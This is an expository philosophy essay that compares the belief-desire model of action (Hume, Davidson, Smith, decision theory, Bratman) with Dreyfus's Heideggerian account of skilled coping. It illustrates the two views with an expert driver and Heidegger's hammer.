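# The belief-desire model of agency and the Heideggerian objection from skilled action

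## The belief-desire model and the objection to it

In the philosophy of action, the belief-desire model explains what a person does by citing a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action will promote it. Philosophers in a tradition that goes back to Martin Heidegger object that most of what people do is a direct, skilled response to the situation in front of them. On this view, belief, desire and deliberation depend on skilled engagement with the world and become involved mainly when that engagement falters.

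Suppose a driver leaving a motorway reaches a tight, wet bend on the slip road and eases off the accelerator. On the belief-desire model, she eases off because she wants to stay on the road and believes that slowing down will keep her there. On the rival account, the bend called for less speed and she responded by easing off, without setting a goal and working out how to achieve it.

The case adapts one from *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004) by the applied mathematician Stuart Dreyfus, who built a theory of skill with his brother Hubert, a philosopher. A competent driver weighs her speed, the road surface and how much of a hurry she is in, decides that she is going too fast, and then decides whether to lift her foot or brake. The expert's foot "simply lifts off the accelerator". Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, keep the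 example and add that the expert's sense of going too fast draws him straight into the action, without his comparing alternatives. The Dreyfus brothers themselves describe the competent driver as deliberating, and the belief-desire model fits her well. The two sides disagree about the expert, and about which of the two drivers a theory of action should treat as the normal case.

David Hume, in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act and that some passion or desire must do it. Donald Davidson gave the belief-desire model its modern form in 1963, when he argued that the belief and desire that make sense of an action also cause it. Heidegger, in *Being and Time* (1927), described people as primarily users of things and only secondarily observers of them. Maurice Merleau-Ponty, in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), treated habit and skill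 as the body's own grasp of a situation. Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) developed Heidegger's and Merleau-Ponty's work into an objection, which he directed at artificial intelligence research from 1965 and later at philosophers of mind and action.

Philosophers disagree about how much of the result is really Heidegger's. In a chapter on Dreyfus's programme, Londen reports that philosophers call the hybrid "Dreydegger", some fondly and some not. In *Hubert Dreyfus*, White observes that Dreyfus tended to credit his ideas to Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, perhaps to a fault.

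### The vocabulary

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives mundane examples, such as that one has a head or that a coffee mug is on the desk. People believe such things all day without thinking about them. The driver believed that wet roads are slippery while she was eating breakfast. Philosophers call a belief occurrent when the person is actively thinking about it and standing, or dispositional, when they are not.

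Desire, too, involves both action and conscious experience. Someone who wants tea will typically make some, feel the lack of it, and keep thinking about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory treats only the tendency to act as essential. On this theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Other theories tie desire to pleasure, to what seems good, to attention or to learning from reward. On the action-based theory, a person can want a mango while she is asleep, and our driver can want to stay on the road without thinking about it.

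That definition of desire mentions belief because neither state alone accounts for an action. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry and thinks the umbrella will help. A stunt driver who had the same beliefs about the bend as our driver, but wanted the car to slide, would keep her foot on the accelerator.

Belief and desire are both propositional attitudes, mental states directed at something that can be true or false. One can believe that the door is open, want it to be open, or fear that it is. These are three different attitudes toward the same proposition, that the door is open.

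Belief and desire differ in their direction of fit. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) recount Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's basket doesn't match his list, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective should correct the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list in that they are meant to match the world, while desires are like the shopper's list in that the world is meant to come to match them. Sobel and Copp do not think this metaphor can define the two states, but it is still useful as a rough guide to the contrast.

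Deliberation is weighing options before acting, consciously or not, as when someone chooses between the train and the car for a journey. A representation is an inner state that stands for something and can be correct or incorrect about it, such as a memory of where one parked. Representation is a wider category than belief. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and steer them down towards the low-oxygen water that suits them. The philosopher Fred Dretske counted the magnets as a representational system but denied that the bacteria believe anything. A physiologist could likewise find that the driver's nervous system represents the curve of the road without thereby finding a belief about it.

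### Three readings of the model

People who accept the belief-desire model can be accepting quite different things.

On the causal reading, the driver's desire to stay on the road and her belief about easing off are inner states that caused her foot to move. This is possibly the most widespread theory of intentional action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*. It implies that if she had lacked the desire or the belief, then, other things being equal, her foot would have stayed where it was. The reading leaves open what kind of inner state a belief is and how the brain realises it.

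On the more modest interpretive reading, beliefs and desires are whatever we need to attribute to someone to make the best sense of her. Daniel Dennett's version is the best known. If a woman boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on food, the belief that a hurricane may be coming, together with some obvious desires, connects these otherwise unrelated actions in one pattern. For Dennett, having the belief is just fitting the pattern. Our driver also fits a pattern, since she slows on wet bends but not on dry straights, slows more with a child in the back, and checks her tyres before winter. Dennett accepted the awkward consequence that a sufficiently good chess program also has beliefs. Davidson thought both that having beliefs means being open to this kind of interpretation and that a person's reasons cause her actions, so a philosopher can hold the causal and interpretive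 readings together.

The architectural reading is the most ambitious. It holds that beliefs and desires are separate items stored in the agent's machinery, which some process retrieves and combines. Jerry Fodor took these items to be sentences in an inner language of thought, and philosophers speak of a "belief box" without meaning a literal box. If he was right, the driver has one stored item that represents the road as wet, another that represents the goal of keeping the car on it, and a process that combines the two and sends a command to the foot. This reading is the closest to an engineer's design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief illustrates it with an imagined robot that stores a sentence for the chemical formula of water and retrieves it when someone asks. Some philosophers who believe in stored representations compare them to maps instead of sentences, because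 moving one mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else at once.

### Three claims in the objection

Londen explains one simple action using both accounts. A man walks into a room, sees a picture hanging crooked and straightens it. The belief-desire theorist says he did this because he believed the picture was crooked and wanted it straight. Dreyfus's followers answer that the picture stood out, in the context of the whole room, as needing adjustment, and that this drew him to adjust it. They call such a pull a solicitation. On their account, the man did not need to represent to himself either that the picture was crooked or the state of affairs in which it would be straight.

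The second account conflates claims of very different strength. The descriptive claim is that people do not experience skilled action as following from beliefs and desires. If asked afterwards what went through her mind, the driver will mention the bend and perhaps the feel of the car through her seat.

The explanatory claim is that beliefs and desires do not produce the action either. Hubert Dreyfus asserted this in a 2005 address, and Gehrman and Schwenkler set out its theses in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*. He held that in skilled coping, his term for fluent and unreflective activity, people respond to the relevant features of a situation without mentally representing those features or the goals that make them relevant. No chain of psychological states connects the input to the response. One argument for this, which does not rest on experience, is that a driver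 makes many small corrections in an hour, and assigning each one its own belief and desire would fill her mind with an implausible number of highly specific states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* lists this among the standard complaints against the model.

The priority claim, which is the most far-reaching, is that only a being already skilfully engaged with things could have beliefs and desires. Londen finds two ideas in it. The foundational idea is that practical engagement makes these attitudes possible and grounds them. The genetic idea is that we cope first, and only when coping breaks down or something catches our interest do we single out features of the situation and start to form beliefs about them. A driver who once skidded on a bend, for example, may come to think of it as an object with a certain radius and camber. Dreyfus's school often defends the foundational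 idea by appeal to the genetic one, and Londen points out that this leaves two gaps. It has to be shown exactly how a content such as "the bend is tight" emerges from coping. Even if it were, it would still be unclear how such a history supports a claim about grounding. This worry seems serious, since the fact that many children learn to add on their fingers does not show that arithmetic is grounded in fingers.

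### How the readings and claims come apart

The driver example shows why we need further argument to infer one of these claims from another, or to reject the whole model after refuting one reading of it, though both inferences are easy to make.

The driver's honest report that she thought of nothing but the road supports the descriptive claim. It does little to support or undermine the causal reading, since standing beliefs and desires can cause actions without coming to mind. White notes that a traditional theorist can go further and suppose that she deliberated without noticing. Dreyfus answered that people read hidden deliberation into experts because they already hold the deliberative picture, not because they have looked carefully at expertise. This is a fair warning, but it applies to both sides, because careful attention to one's own driving does not reveal what makes one's foot move,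 whichever picture one started with.

Suppose physiologists trace the whole movement and find no stored item about wetness and no stored goal, only a trained link between what she sees and feels and what her ankle does. The architectural reading would then be false of this action. The interpretive reading would still hold, because she slows when a person with her concerns would slow. The causal reading might also hold. The trained link may operate only while she wants to stay on the road, and her wanting would then be one of the causes even though it isn't stored as a separate item.

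A different result would be stronger evidence against the model. Suppose the driver is in a simulator, where she knows that a skid is harmless, and is told to spin the car. She wants to spin it and believes that lifting her foot will prevent this, but her foot lifts anyway. The causal reading fails for that movement because she lacks the desire that is supposed to explain it. The interpretive reading is somewhat weakened too, since what she did no longer makes sense given what she wants. Whether skilled people behave like this has to be settled by experiment, not by reflection on the experience of driving.

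The priority claim is also independent of the explanatory claim. Belief plays no part in blinking at a puff of air, but nobody concludes that belief depends on blinking, so the explanatory claim could be true of many movements without supporting the priority claim. The priority claim could also be true without supporting the explanatory claim. Perhaps no creature could have beliefs unless it could first find its way around its surroundings, but an adult who has beliefs might still ease off the accelerator because of them.

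Some of the disagreement is about how much of an action beliefs and desires explain. The driver is on the slip road because she is going home, and she chose the route. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, defenders of the causal theory stress that skilled coping usually serves longer-term goals and intentions of this kind. They add that motor schemata, learned routines of movement that run automatically, can handle the details. Dreyfus's side can grant that she planned the journey but deny that the plan extends to the movements of her ankle.

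This matters to theories of agency because many of them start from beliefs and preferences and ask what an agent who has them will or ought to do. Decision theory does this with probabilities and utilities. The belief-desire model is still fairly common in ethics and the philosophy of psychology, although most philosophers of action now add intention as a third state that does not reduce to the other two. The standard causal theory defines agency as the capacity to act intentionally, which a being has just in case mental states of this sort would cause the right movements in the right way. If this account covered all agency and the explanatory claim were true, the expert driver would not be exercising agency when she is driving best.

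Few people would accept that. One way to avoid it is to say that the theory covers only intentional agency, which is one important kind, and leaves room for others. How much this concession limits the theory depends on how much of human life is coping. If Dreyfus was right that most of it is, the theory describes a minority of what people do. If the priority claim is also right, the theory takes for granted the states whose possibility it ought to explain. The force of the objection also depends on how the theory is interpreted. The driver's report and her physiology pose little threat to an economist who treats preferences as a summary of what people choose, but they matter a good deal for a psychologist who posits stored goals.

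## How the model explains and predicts an action

When Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers were convinced that a person's reasons could not cause anything. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, Davidson did more than anyone to overturn that consensus.

On Davidson's account, someone who acts for a reason has a pro-attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that what she is doing is an action of that kind. He called this pair a primary reason. "Pro-attitude" covers anything that inclines a person towards an action, from a passing urge to a sense of duty. A driver who eases off on a wet bend has a pro-attitude towards actions that keep the car on the road, and she believes that lifting her foot is one of them. In conversation she would give only half of this reason ("the road was wet"), because the other half is obvious.

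The primary reason also distinguishes what the driver does on purpose from what she does unintentionally. Davidson imagined someone who flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar he knows nothing about. Davidson held that the person makes a single bodily movement, which can be described in several ways and is intentional only under the descriptions that connect with what he wanted and believed. If the driver annoys the motorist behind her by slowing down, slowing the car and annoying him are the same movement, but it is intentional only when described as slowing the car.

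### The reason she had and the reason she acted on

A. I. Melden agreed that citing a desire makes an action intelligible but denied that the desire causes it, because he thought a cause must be logically independent of its effect. A driver intentionally signals a turn only if she wants or intends to signal one, so the wanting and the signalling aren't logically independent. Davidson answered that logical connections hold between descriptions, while causation holds between events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action illustrates the reply with sunburn, which the sun causes even though red skin counts as sunburn only if the sun produced it.

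Davidson's positive argument starts from the fact that people often have more reasons than they act on. In the encyclopedia's example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. He would also like a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it, but that isn't why he went. Both pairs of attitudes would make the trip sensible. Davidson explains the difference by saying that only the wish for a haircut caused the trip. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, presents this as an argument from the lack of any real alternative. If explaining an action only meant showing that it was reasonable, the explanation would leave out the connection we express by saying that someone acted "because" of a reason.

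Löhrer and Sehon reject the causal view and try to supply an alternative. They consider Mary, who eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. Suppose she would still have eaten it if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy. Then health was her reason. On their view, these conditionals are true because of the goal she was pursuing, and no causal link from a mental state to her action is needed. This account does separate the two reasons, but it treats goal-directedness as basic, and a causal theorist will want to know what makes her action goal-directed.

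Davidson's argument, if it succeeds, shows only that any reason for which the expert driver lifted her foot was a cause of her doing so. Hubert Dreyfus denied that she has a reason of this sort, so a defender of the model needs separate grounds for saying that she does. Her testimony is weak evidence. Davidson thought that people usually know their reasons without consulting evidence, though he allowed that they can be wrong. Cushman (2022), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes how people concoct, after acting, the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and then often adopt them. He suggests that this is useful because it carries information from habit, instinct and social norms into conscious reasoning. If he is right, the driver could sincerely say that she slowed down to stay on the road, and even come to have that aim, even if it didn't cause her to lift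 her foot.

### Why a desire has to be there

Davidson's scheme requires a pro-attitude in every case, but he supported this requirement mostly with examples. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, argued for it directly, and began by replacing the metaphor of direction of fit with a claim about dispositions. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is not, whereas a desire that it be so tends to persist and disposes the person to bring it about. When our driver sees the car drifting over the white line, she stops believing that it is in its lane but still wants it to be there, so she steers back.

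Smith argued from this that motivation needs a desire. Having a motivating reason involves having a goal, and having a goal means being in a state that the world must come to fit. Only desires are states of that kind, so a belief can never motivate anyone by itself.

The last step is the weak one, since some beliefs might both represent the world and motivate action. Smith replied that a state with both directions of fit would be incoherent, because when the agent perceived that the car had left its lane, the state would have to disappear and persist at once. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, points out that this follows only if both directions concern the same content. Someone's belief that adultery is wrong might tend to disappear when she meets a good argument that it isn't, and also dispose her to be faithful, which is different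 from trying to make adultery wrong.

Smith also argued that such a belief could never be present without the motivation, whereas depressed people seem to keep their moral views and lose all drive to act on them. Bromwich answers that he merely asserts that their views survive intact, and she cites clinical studies in which depression distorts thinking as well as motivation. Her evidence does not settle the matter either, because a depressed man may have an unduly bleak picture of his future and still believe, as before, that he ought to ring his mother. In a reply to Smith the same year, *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), Philip Pettit complained that Smith's arguments would not settle the central issue, which still seems right about this argument.

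Another worry is that the requirement is true only because it is empty. Hopes and wishes also have the direction of fit that Smith assigned to desire, and he was content to speak of pro-attitudes instead. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare make the point that if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then a desire trivially lies behind every action. Adrian Piper makes the same complaint in *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*. She argues that if acting makes it true by definition that I wanted the result, but I look carefully and find no such want in myself, the desire has become a theoretical posit. She adds that the Tabwa, an African people, answer questions about what someone wants by describing what people normally do in the circumstances, and do not seem to have the concept of desire. This is weak evidence about what moves the Tabwa, since people can have states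 they don't have a word for, but it suggests that desires are less obvious to introspection than Europeans tend to assume.

Smith's definition has some content, because a disposition has to show itself across a range of cases. The driver wants the car in its lane only if she would also correct for a gust of wind or a sloping surface. But this requirement is easy to meet, and a lane-keeping system arguably meets it. Dreyfus's expert meets it too, whatever her experience is like and whether or not she has a separately stored goal. A defender who relies on Smith's definition can therefore easily credit the expert with a desire, but has said very little about how she drives.

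Smith later decided that a belief and a desire were not enough. In *Beyond Belief and Desire* he argues that the agent must also exercise a capacity for instrumental rationality, which is the capacity to put ends and means together. A driver may want to get home sooner and know that the next exit is quicker, yet drive past it because she never connects the two. Sinhababu defends the simpler view that an action requires no mental states other than a desire and a means-end belief.

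### Degrees of belief and desire

So far the model can say what counts in favour of easing off, but the driver also has a reason to keep her speed, since she wants to get home. Decision theorists deal with competing considerations by giving belief and desire degrees. A probability P(s) measures how confident she is that the world is in state s. A utility u(a,s) measures how much she values the result of doing a in that state. The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

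EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) u(a,s)

Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that the road will grip and 10 per cent confident that it will be slippery. The utilities below are invented.

| Option | Road grips (0.9) | Road slips (0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 10 | −200 | 9 − 20 = −11 |
| Ease off | 8 | −20 | 7.2 − 2 = 5.2 |
| Brake hard | 4 | −100 | 3.6 − 10 = −6.4 |

Easing off has the higher expected utility, although she thinks the road will probably grip. Compared with easing off, keeping her speed would give her only 2 more units of utility if the road grips and 180 fewer if it doesn't. If p is the chance of slipping, keeping speed has an expected utility of 10 − 210p and easing off has 8 − 28p, so keeping speed is better only when p is below 2/182, or about 0.011. Hard braking is worse than easing off on either surface, so it is never the best choice, however confident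 she is about the road.

The model predicts actions in the same way. We change one ingredient, hold the rest fixed, and see which option ranks highest. If the driver learns that the shine on the tarmac is fresh paint and her p falls to 0.005, she should keep her speed. If she has a sleeping child in the back and minds a skid more, she should ease off at a lower p than before.

The model doesn't assume that drivers can know these numbers by introspection. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) how to infer them from preferences. Suppose the driver can choose between a prize if the road is slippery and the same prize if she draws a red ball from a bag of a hundred balls. If she doesn't care which she gets when ten of the balls are red, her probability for a slippery road is 0.1. Her choices among gambles with different outcomes determine her utilities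 in a similar way.

Savage's representation theorem applies to someone whose preferences, taken as a whole, meet certain conditions. She must be able to rank any two options, and if she prefers a to b and b to c, she must prefer a to c. She must also obey the sure-thing principle. If two options would have the same result on a slippery road, for example, her choice between them must not depend on what that result is. The other conditions are more technical, such as the requirement, roughly, that how much she values an outcome does not depend on the state in which she gets it. Savage proved that if her preferences meet all the conditions, there is exactly one set of probabilities, and one set of utilities apart from the choice of zero and unit, on which she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Real people often violate the conditions. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais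 devised a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people violate the sure-thing principle.

The theorem shows that a person with coherent preferences can be described as if she were maximising expected utility, whatever process produced those preferences. A driver who calculated her speed, a driver who copied her instructor and a driver whose foot responds directly to the look of the bend could all have the same preferences, and so fit the same expected-utility description. Describing Dreyfus's expert in this way is therefore compatible with everything he said about her.

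Determining the numbers also takes a great many preferences. A second driver might think the road only about 5.3 per cent likely to be slippery but mind each of the bad results twice as much, at −400, −40 and −200. Her expected utilities are the first driver's divided by 0.95, so she ranks the three options in the same order. To tell the two women apart, Savage would have to ask about options that neither has ever faced, such as one that guarantees a crash if the road grips. A driver's choices, even on a thousand ordinary bends, may not show how much of her caution comes from belief and how much from desire.

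### Predicting without looking inside

Daniel Dennett considered it a strength that the model does not describe the underlying process. In his method of prediction, the intentional stance, one treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given what it can perceive and what it ought to want given its needs, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants in light of those beliefs. A passenger can use this method to predict that the driver will slow down. Predicting the same movement from the physics of the driver's nerves would be hopeless in practice.

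The method limits which beliefs and desires we can attribute, because careless attributions lead to false predictions. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* applies it to a thermostat that controls an air conditioner. A desire for the room to be comfortable does not fit the thermostat's behaviour, because it does nothing to close the blinds on a hot day, and it will chill an already cool room if the sun falls on its thermometer. The much narrower desire to switch on the cooling at a certain reading predicts its behaviour correctly.

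According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, defenders of the causal theory usually hold that attributing a belief is appropriate only if the agent has an inner state with the right content. They can say that the intentional stance works so well on people because people have inner states that function as beliefs and desires. Dennett can reply that evolution and learning have shaped creatures to behave sensibly on the whole, which would explain the success without a separate inner state for each belief. The two sides would agree about nearly every prediction, but Dreyfus's claim that skilled coping involves no mental representation threatens the causal theorists' view much more than Dennett's.

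### Intention as a third state

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that an intention settles what to do, which neither a desire nor a belief does. Desires only weigh for or against an action. I may want clean teeth and believe that I must see a dentist to get them, and still not go until I form the intention to.

Intentions differ from desires in several ways. The driver can want to be home by six and also want to visit a friend across town, knowing that she cannot do both, but it would be a mistake to intend both. Once she intends to visit the friend, she has new problems to solve, such as which exit to take, and she rules out options that don't fit. She also doesn't reopen the question at every junction, which helps because people have limited time to think. And if two routes are equally good, her beliefs and desires favour neither, yet she has to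 settle on one.

Davidson came to accept that intentions do not reduce to beliefs and desires. In 1992 David Velleman used the phrase "standard story" for a version of the model in which desire and belief jointly cause an intention, which then causes the bodily movement. Computer scientists later built software agents on the same three-part scheme. Sinhababu's two-state theory remains a minority position. Its defenders can say that an intention is a desire strong enough to prevail, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, but it is then harder to explain why having two incompatible intentions is a mistake when having two incompatible desires is not.

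Bratman's argument draws its strength from planning, so it bears on the driver's choice of route more than on the movement of her foot.

### Attitudes that cause the wrong thing

Davidson himself found a serious difficulty for the causal theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his hands loosen, and the other man falls. They gave him a reason to let go and caused him to let go, but he did not do it intentionally. According to Brewer, the desire and belief caused the movement, but the fact that they were reasons for it played no part in causing it.

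Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Some versions are fairly easy to handle. In another of Davidson's cases, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. A theorist can exclude this case by requiring that the result come about roughly as planned. The climber's case is harder because the deviance comes before the movement, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, no solution has become standard. As Speaks points out, Davidson's 1963 paper claimed only that being caused by a matching belief and desire is necessary for an action to be intentional, not that it is sufficient. One can add that the belief and desire must cause the action "in the right way", but until someone explains what that means, Davidson's "because" may be as mysterious as the one he criticized in his opponents'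 accounts.

The most promising replies appeal to control. Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop require the movement to be sensitive to the attitudes behind it and to the circumstances. If the rope had been stickier, a man who was dropping his partner on purpose would have opened his hands wider, but the unnerved climber would not have. Harry Frankfurt objected to looking only at what happens before the movement. He held that a movement is an action because the agent guides it while it is happening. Many causal theorists have accommodated this by requiring the desire to keep guiding the behaviour it started. Di Nucci (2013) argues in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that they should stop trying to rescue the causal theory and build the theory of action on control from the start.

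These replies make expert driving look like a paradigm of action. A learner who is so frightened by the thought of skidding that her leg jerks off the pedal is like the climber. The expert, by contrast, lifts her foot further for a tighter bend and puts it back when she feels the tyres grip. But her movements could be responding to a belief and a desire or simply to the road. The causal theory requires the belief and desire to guide the movement, and this does not follow from the movement's being well guided.

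### The missing agent

Velleman thought that the standard story left something out even when the causation was not deviant. Suppose a man meets an old friend to patch up a minor quarrel. His friend's offhand remarks provoke him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that over the preceding weeks his grievances had hardened into a resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolve had sharpened his replies. His attitudes caused his behaviour and made sense of it, yet he may feel that they produced it without his participation. Velleman concluded that an attitude the agent cannot disown must play the agent's role, and he proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Bratman gave a similar role to a person's long-term policies about which desires to count as reasons.

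Alfred Mele replies that the agent was never missing. Desires don't deliberate or decide, so no desire could be the agent except metaphorically. The agent is the human being who met his friend, and he took part in the quarrel, though defectively. This seems the better view of the quarrel, and it leaves the theory of wholehearted or self-controlled action as a separate project. Dreyfus makes almost the opposite complaint. He describes people who are fully absorbed in what they do, and says that the attitudes are missing.

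### Acting from feeling and acting against belief

In a 1991 paper, Rosalind Hursthouse described what she called arational actions, such as a woman gouging the eyes out of a photograph of another woman she hates, or someone jumping for joy or ruffling a child's hair. Hursthouse held that people do these things intentionally, in the grip of an emotion, but not for the sake of anything. The woman doesn't believe that scratching the photograph will hurt her enemy. Attributing that belief to her, or a secret aim of relieving tension, would be inventing a reason to fit the theory.

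Smith replied that the theory demands much less. The woman wants to scratch out the eyes in the photograph, and she believes that she can do it by moving her nails in a certain way. Her hatred explains why she has such an odd desire, and the belief-desire model never ruled out this further explanation of where a desire comes from. The reply works, but the explanation it saves is meagre. If we are told that she scratched at the picture because she wanted to, we learn that she did it on purpose, but her hatred explains nearly everything else.

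Other emotional acts do have a purpose, but the person discovers it late. *Two kinds of purposive action* gives the example of Ayesha, who senses instinctively that kissing Tom would console him, and kisses him. To say why she did it, she has to reconstruct her reasons, much as she would a stranger's. She then keeps kissing him, partly because she now finds it reasonable. The standard story fits the later kisses better than the first, even though they may all look alike.

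Tamar Gendler's cases are harder for the model to explain, because people in them respond in ways that conflict with their beliefs. Visitors to the glass walkway above the Grand Canyon believe it will hold them, but many tremble or shrink back. In an experiment that Paul Rozin and colleagues published in 1986, people poured sugar into two bottles and themselves stuck a "sodium cyanide" label on one. They were then reluctant to drink sugar water made from that bottle. Gendler argued in 2008 that such people have, besides their beliefs, an *alief*: an automatic, associative state that joins a way of seeing the situation to a feeling and a readiness to move. On the walkway it would be something like "long way down, dangerous, get back". Unlike a belief, it doesn't change when the visitor reads an engineer's report that the walkway is safe.

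Defenders of the model have a good answer to some of this. Trembling is not an action, so the model doesn't have to explain it. A visitor who steps back to solid ground may want to stop feeling frightened and believe that stepping back will achieve that, which is rational. Eric Mandelbaum raised a different objection to alief in 2013. If an alief has a content that can be true or false, it looks like a belief that is inconsistent with others the person holds. If it is only a string of associations, it is unclear how it could explain behaviour as apt as moving away from an edge.

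The answer about wanting to stop the fear covers people who notice their fear and act on it, but not a visitor who finds that she has already stepped back. The sight of the drop seems to have moved her directly, much as Dreyfus thought the bend lifts the expert's foot, although Gendler's explanation still includes a state that represents the drop as dangerous. Gendler's description would also fit the driver in the simulator who wants to spin the car but whose foot lifts anyway. We would need further evidence to show that the same kind of state moves her foot in ordinary driving, when she also wants to lift it.

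## Heidegger on using things and on what belief and desire presuppose

In *Being and Time*, Heidegger starts from ordinary things, such as the latch a person uses to open a door, rather than unusual ones like glass walkways and sugar bottles with poison labels. He does not discuss the belief-desire model by name, but he criticizes the assumption, which he traces from the Greeks through Descartes, that people relate to the world first of all as observers who know objects. Anyone who makes this assumption will tend to think of action as knowledge with something added, such as a desire.

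Heidegger calls the kind of being that each of us is *Dasein*, an ordinary German word for existence. Dasein differs from a stone in that its own life is an issue for it. In section 12, Heidegger explains that Dasein is in the world the way someone lives in a familiar place, not the way water is in a glass. He calls this condition being-in-the-world and argues that both belief and desire depend on it.

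### The hammer and its surroundings

Heidegger uses "equipment" to mean things as we encounter them in use. In section 15 he says that, strictly, there is no such thing as *an* equipment. A pen, for example, is a pen only along with ink, paper, a table, a lamp and a room to write in. Someone who walks into a study first encounters the room, as a place to live or work in, and only then the separate pieces of furniture.

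His best-known example is the hammer. The less a carpenter stares at her hammer and the more she hammers with it, the more fully she encounters it as what it is. Heidegger calls the hammer's way of being in use readiness-to-hand. If she only observed the hammer, she would find something present-at-hand, an object with a certain shape and weight. When the work goes well she hardly notices the hammer, because she is concerned with what she is making. The product also refers to other things. A shoe, for example, needs leather, which comes from an animal that somebody reared, and it is made for someone to wear.

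Heidegger says that the carpenter's use of her tools has its own kind of sight, circumspection, in which she takes in the nail and the board in light of the job. In section 17 he gives the example of a red arrow that drivers of some 1920s cars could move to show which way they would turn. Other people on the road give way or stop, which shows that they understand the arrow. Someone who stares at it, or looks over at the spot it points to, has missed what it is for. For Heidegger, giving way is itself the appropriate way of understanding the sign, whereas a belief-desire theorist would say that the others believe the car is about to turn and want to avoid a collision.

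In section 18 of *Being and Time*, Heidegger traces what a hammer is for. The hammer is for hammering, hammering is for fastening something, and fastening is for protection against bad weather. The protection is for the sake of sheltering Dasein. The series stops there because living in shelter is a way for someone to be, not a tool for something else. Heidegger calls this end point the for-the-sake-of-which. Rouse, in *Coping with Intentionality*, gives being a teacher, a parent or a politically engaged citizen as examples, and stresses that none of these is a definite goal. Being a parent is never completed in the way a roof is. If Rouse is right, the belief-desire model is wrong to end such a series with a desire for some outcome.

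### When something goes wrong

We notice equipment when it fails, and in section 16 Heidegger distinguishes three ways this happens. If the head of the hammer comes loose, the carpenter finds this out by hammering, not by inspecting it. The hammer becomes conspicuous. She now sees it as an object with a certain appearance, and she notices the purpose it no longer serves and the rest of the workshop she was relying on.

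If the nails are missing, she is left with a hammer and boards she can't use. Heidegger calls the hammer and boards obtrusive, and they become more so the more urgently she needs the nails. She sees for the first time what the nails were for and what they went with. Something can also be in the way without being broken or missing, like a stack of timber on the bench. Heidegger calls this obstinacy, and it makes her notice a job she has to deal with before she can carry on.

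For Heidegger, a broken hammer is still equipment, a thing to mend or push aside, so a breakdown alone does not turn its user into an observer. In section 69 he argues that stopping work is not enough to produce a theoretical attitude, because someone who pauses to check a joint is still concerned with the job. "The hammer is heavy" can mean that it will be hard to swing, or that it has a certain mass. In the second sense, the hammer can't be *too* heavy, since nothing is too heavy except for some purpose. The shift from the first sense to the second is a change in how the speaker understands the hammer, and it can happen without any breakdown. Theoretical work also involves a lot of handling, as when a biologist prepares a slide or an archaeologist digs.

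In the same section, Heidegger gives an account of deliberation that is surprisingly close to the belief-desire model. Deliberation has an "if–then" form, in which the "if" states an end and the "then" states a means, as in "if the joint is to hold, then I'll need longer nails". Heidegger adds that the carpenter can reason like this only because she already understands how nails, joints and roofs relate to one another. Deliberating brings some of these relations into focus, but it is not how she first discovers that nails are for fastening.

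### What belief depends on

In section 13 Heidegger argues that knowing is a "founded mode" of being-in-the-world. His translators trace the term to Edmund Husserl, for whom one thing is founded on another if it can exist only in a whole that includes the other, much as a colour needs a surface. Founding is therefore a matter of dependence rather than order in time.

1. To know a thing by observing it is to take it as something and work out what it is like.
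2. A person who does this holds back from making, handling or using things.
3. Only someone who is already involved with things can hold back from them.
4. Merely thinking about things, forgetting them and being wrong about them are also modified forms of this involvement.
5. So knowing and believing depend on an involvement that they do not create.

Heidegger thinks this removes an old puzzle. If knowledge is something inside a person, we have to ask how she gets out of her "inner sphere" to the objects. On his account she was never shut inside one, because even when she only thinks about the hammer, she is related to the hammer itself and not to a copy of it in her mind.

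The second and third steps are weak as they stand. Someone can watch a tennis match without ever having played tennis, so there is no tennis-playing for her to hold back from. Heidegger can answer that she is still familiar with a world of games, seats and other people, and that this familiarity lets her see a match instead of moving shapes. This seems right, but it changes the argument, which now depends on familiarity. Heidegger therefore needs a separate reason to deny that familiarity consists of beliefs.

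Another difficulty is that something can come first in experience without coming first in an explanation. A fluent reader notices words and rarely notices letters, but which word she sees still depends on the letters. Similarly, the carpenter's brain may register the hammer's shape and distance before it registers what the hammer is for, even if she never experiences the shape apart from the use.

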